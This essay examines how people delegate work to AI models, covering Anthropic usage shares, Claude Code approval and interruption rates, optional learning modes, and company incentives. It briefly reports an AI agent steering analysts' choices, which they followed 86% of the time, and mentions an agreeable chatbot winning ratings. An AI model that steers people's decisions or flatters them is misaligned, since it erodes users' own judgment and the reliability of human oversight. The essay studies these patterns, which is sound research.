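Anthropic publishes regular figures on how people use Claude in its Economic Index. It classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little input, and as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. Within automation, "directive" conversations are those in which the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with minimal back-and-forth. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported these shares for Claude.ai:

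| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmented | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automated | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive (part of automated) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February 2026, because a few more people were checking work or learning. The earlier rise came mainly from people revising work with Claude. Asking for three versions of an email counts as augmentation, so the augmented share greatly overstates how many people are trying to learn.

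The shares for Claude.ai also leave out a growing part of the work, because programmers have been moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared how much people delegate in Claude Code and in its chat and office products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Only about a third of the overall difference in delegation came from people making different things. The difference persisted when the same model did the work, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model.

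This makes it hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. A person who revises an article 13 times in one window and not at all in another may be doing what each window makes easy.

People also delegate consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In a separate study, summarised by Anthropic (2026), a Stanford University team found such work in over half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, but these users varied in how much they understood of the result or learned from it.

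### What experienced users check

As people gain experience, they might delegate more to an assistant, or they might learn when to check its work. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over whole tasks less often than newer users and revised more. They were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. But people who got little out of Claude may have left before six months, which would make those who stayed look more skilled.

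Experienced users of coding agents automatically approve more of the agent's actions, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9%.

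This could mean that experienced users have stopped inspecting every action and now intervene when something looks wrong. But someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, so people who switch approvals off will interrupt more even if they watch no more closely. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes in its own account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may just be people adjusting a setting to suit themselves.

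Asking for approval at every step did not make people check carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and swapped one request in each session for an obviously dangerous one. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care.

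Users examine plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

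People save their attention for the decisions where it is most useful, which is encouraging for the judgment view, but an agent can influence those decisions too. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the analysts can't have been agreeing just because the agent had found the better option. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the analysts had less say in the result than a record of who made each decision would suggest.

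### Optional learning modes

In 2025, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each added a mode for people who want to learn.

| Mode | What it changed at launch | How users controlled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's study mode | Guiding questions, hints, explanations in stages and short checks of understanding | Could turn it on or off during a conversation |
| Claude's learning mode | Questions that lead the user through the reasoning; in Claude Code, a version that leaves some pieces of code for the user to write | Could choose it or return to normal replies |
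| Gemini's Guided Learning | Step-by-step explanations with questions, pictures, videos and quizzes | Could choose it for a conversation or use an ordinary chat |

All three are optional, so a student can turn off study mode when homework is due.

Anthropic's Economic Index identifies learning by what people ask for, not by whether they have turned on a learning mode, so it can't show how popular the mode is. The closest evidence comes from the school trials of Khanmigo and GPT Tutor. But students seldom used Khanmigo, and GPT Tutor relied on solutions and advice that teachers had prepared for each problem, which a general assistant doesn't have.

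Even if a company published the share of users who turn on its learning mode, that figure wouldn't show whether the mode works, because those users are probably more eager to learn than the rest. The company could find out by offering the mode prominently to a random half of new users, then testing both halves without the assistant a month later.

### What companies gain and lose

A customer who can't work without an assistant is likely to keep paying for it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 4% of customers cancel each month. The average customer then stays for 25 months and pays $500. If a teaching feature raises monthly cancellations to 5%, because some customers find the lessons tiresome or no longer need the assistant, the average customer stays for 20 months and pays $400.

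Mistakes also lose customers. If the same feature helps people catch errors that would have led 2% of them to cancel each month, the monthly cancellation rate falls to 3% and the average customer pays about $667 in total. These numbers are invented, but they show that teaching can be profitable even if it makes some customers independent.

However, people cancel over a mistake only if they notice it. A borrower who sees an obviously wrong monthly payment of $1,237.51 may never use the assistant again, while one who sees a wrong but plausible $384.73 may recommend it to friends. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to fix obvious errors than subtle ones. Ratings have the same weakness, as Bo and colleagues' experiment with an agreeable chatbot showed.

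Employers have mixed incentives too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. A firm in that position will pay for software that asks its staff fewer questions. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use its automatic approvals complete about 25% more packages of code changes, though teams that adopted the feature may already have been more productive.

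Anthropic needs people who can tell whether the work is any good. Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise judgment and autonomy over technical expertise, and that junior posts make up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Anthropic sells AI and uses it far more than most firms do, so others may not follow. If they do, they will want experienced judgment while offering fewer people the junior work that used to build it.

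Products that teach make money more reliably when the buyer wants the user to learn. A school that buys a maths programme, for example, can judge it by exam results rather than by how much pupils enjoy it. An accounting firm could pay for software that makes trainees build their own loan tables, because it will later need people who can review such tables. The borrower, however, pays for the spreadsheet themselves and just wants the number.

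### What people say they want

The "paradox of the active user" suggests that people will choose the quick answer, as the chess students did even though they knew they relied on help too much. But choosing the quick answer is not always a lapse. In the survey for Anthropic's June edition, about 9,700 Claude users described what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over tedious work and leave them more free time, so some must have hoped for both. Which hope applies to a loan table depends on whether the person finds it tedious.

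People can also give such answers without having to act on them. Someone can sincerely hope for meaningful work in ten years and still resent a lesson tonight. In the same survey, 68% said they learn more when using AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But people often misjudge how much they have learned, and Anthropic accepts that these answers don't rule out a loss of skill.

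Clicks and survey answers don't show what people would endorse on reflection, which is the standard that Claude's constitution uses. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on longer-term outcomes and having them check in with users occasionally. A week after building a loan table for a trainee, an assistant could ask whether they wish they had tried it first, and invite them to build the next one alone. The company would have to wait for its data, and few people would reply, but those who did would know by then whether they could do the work themselves.
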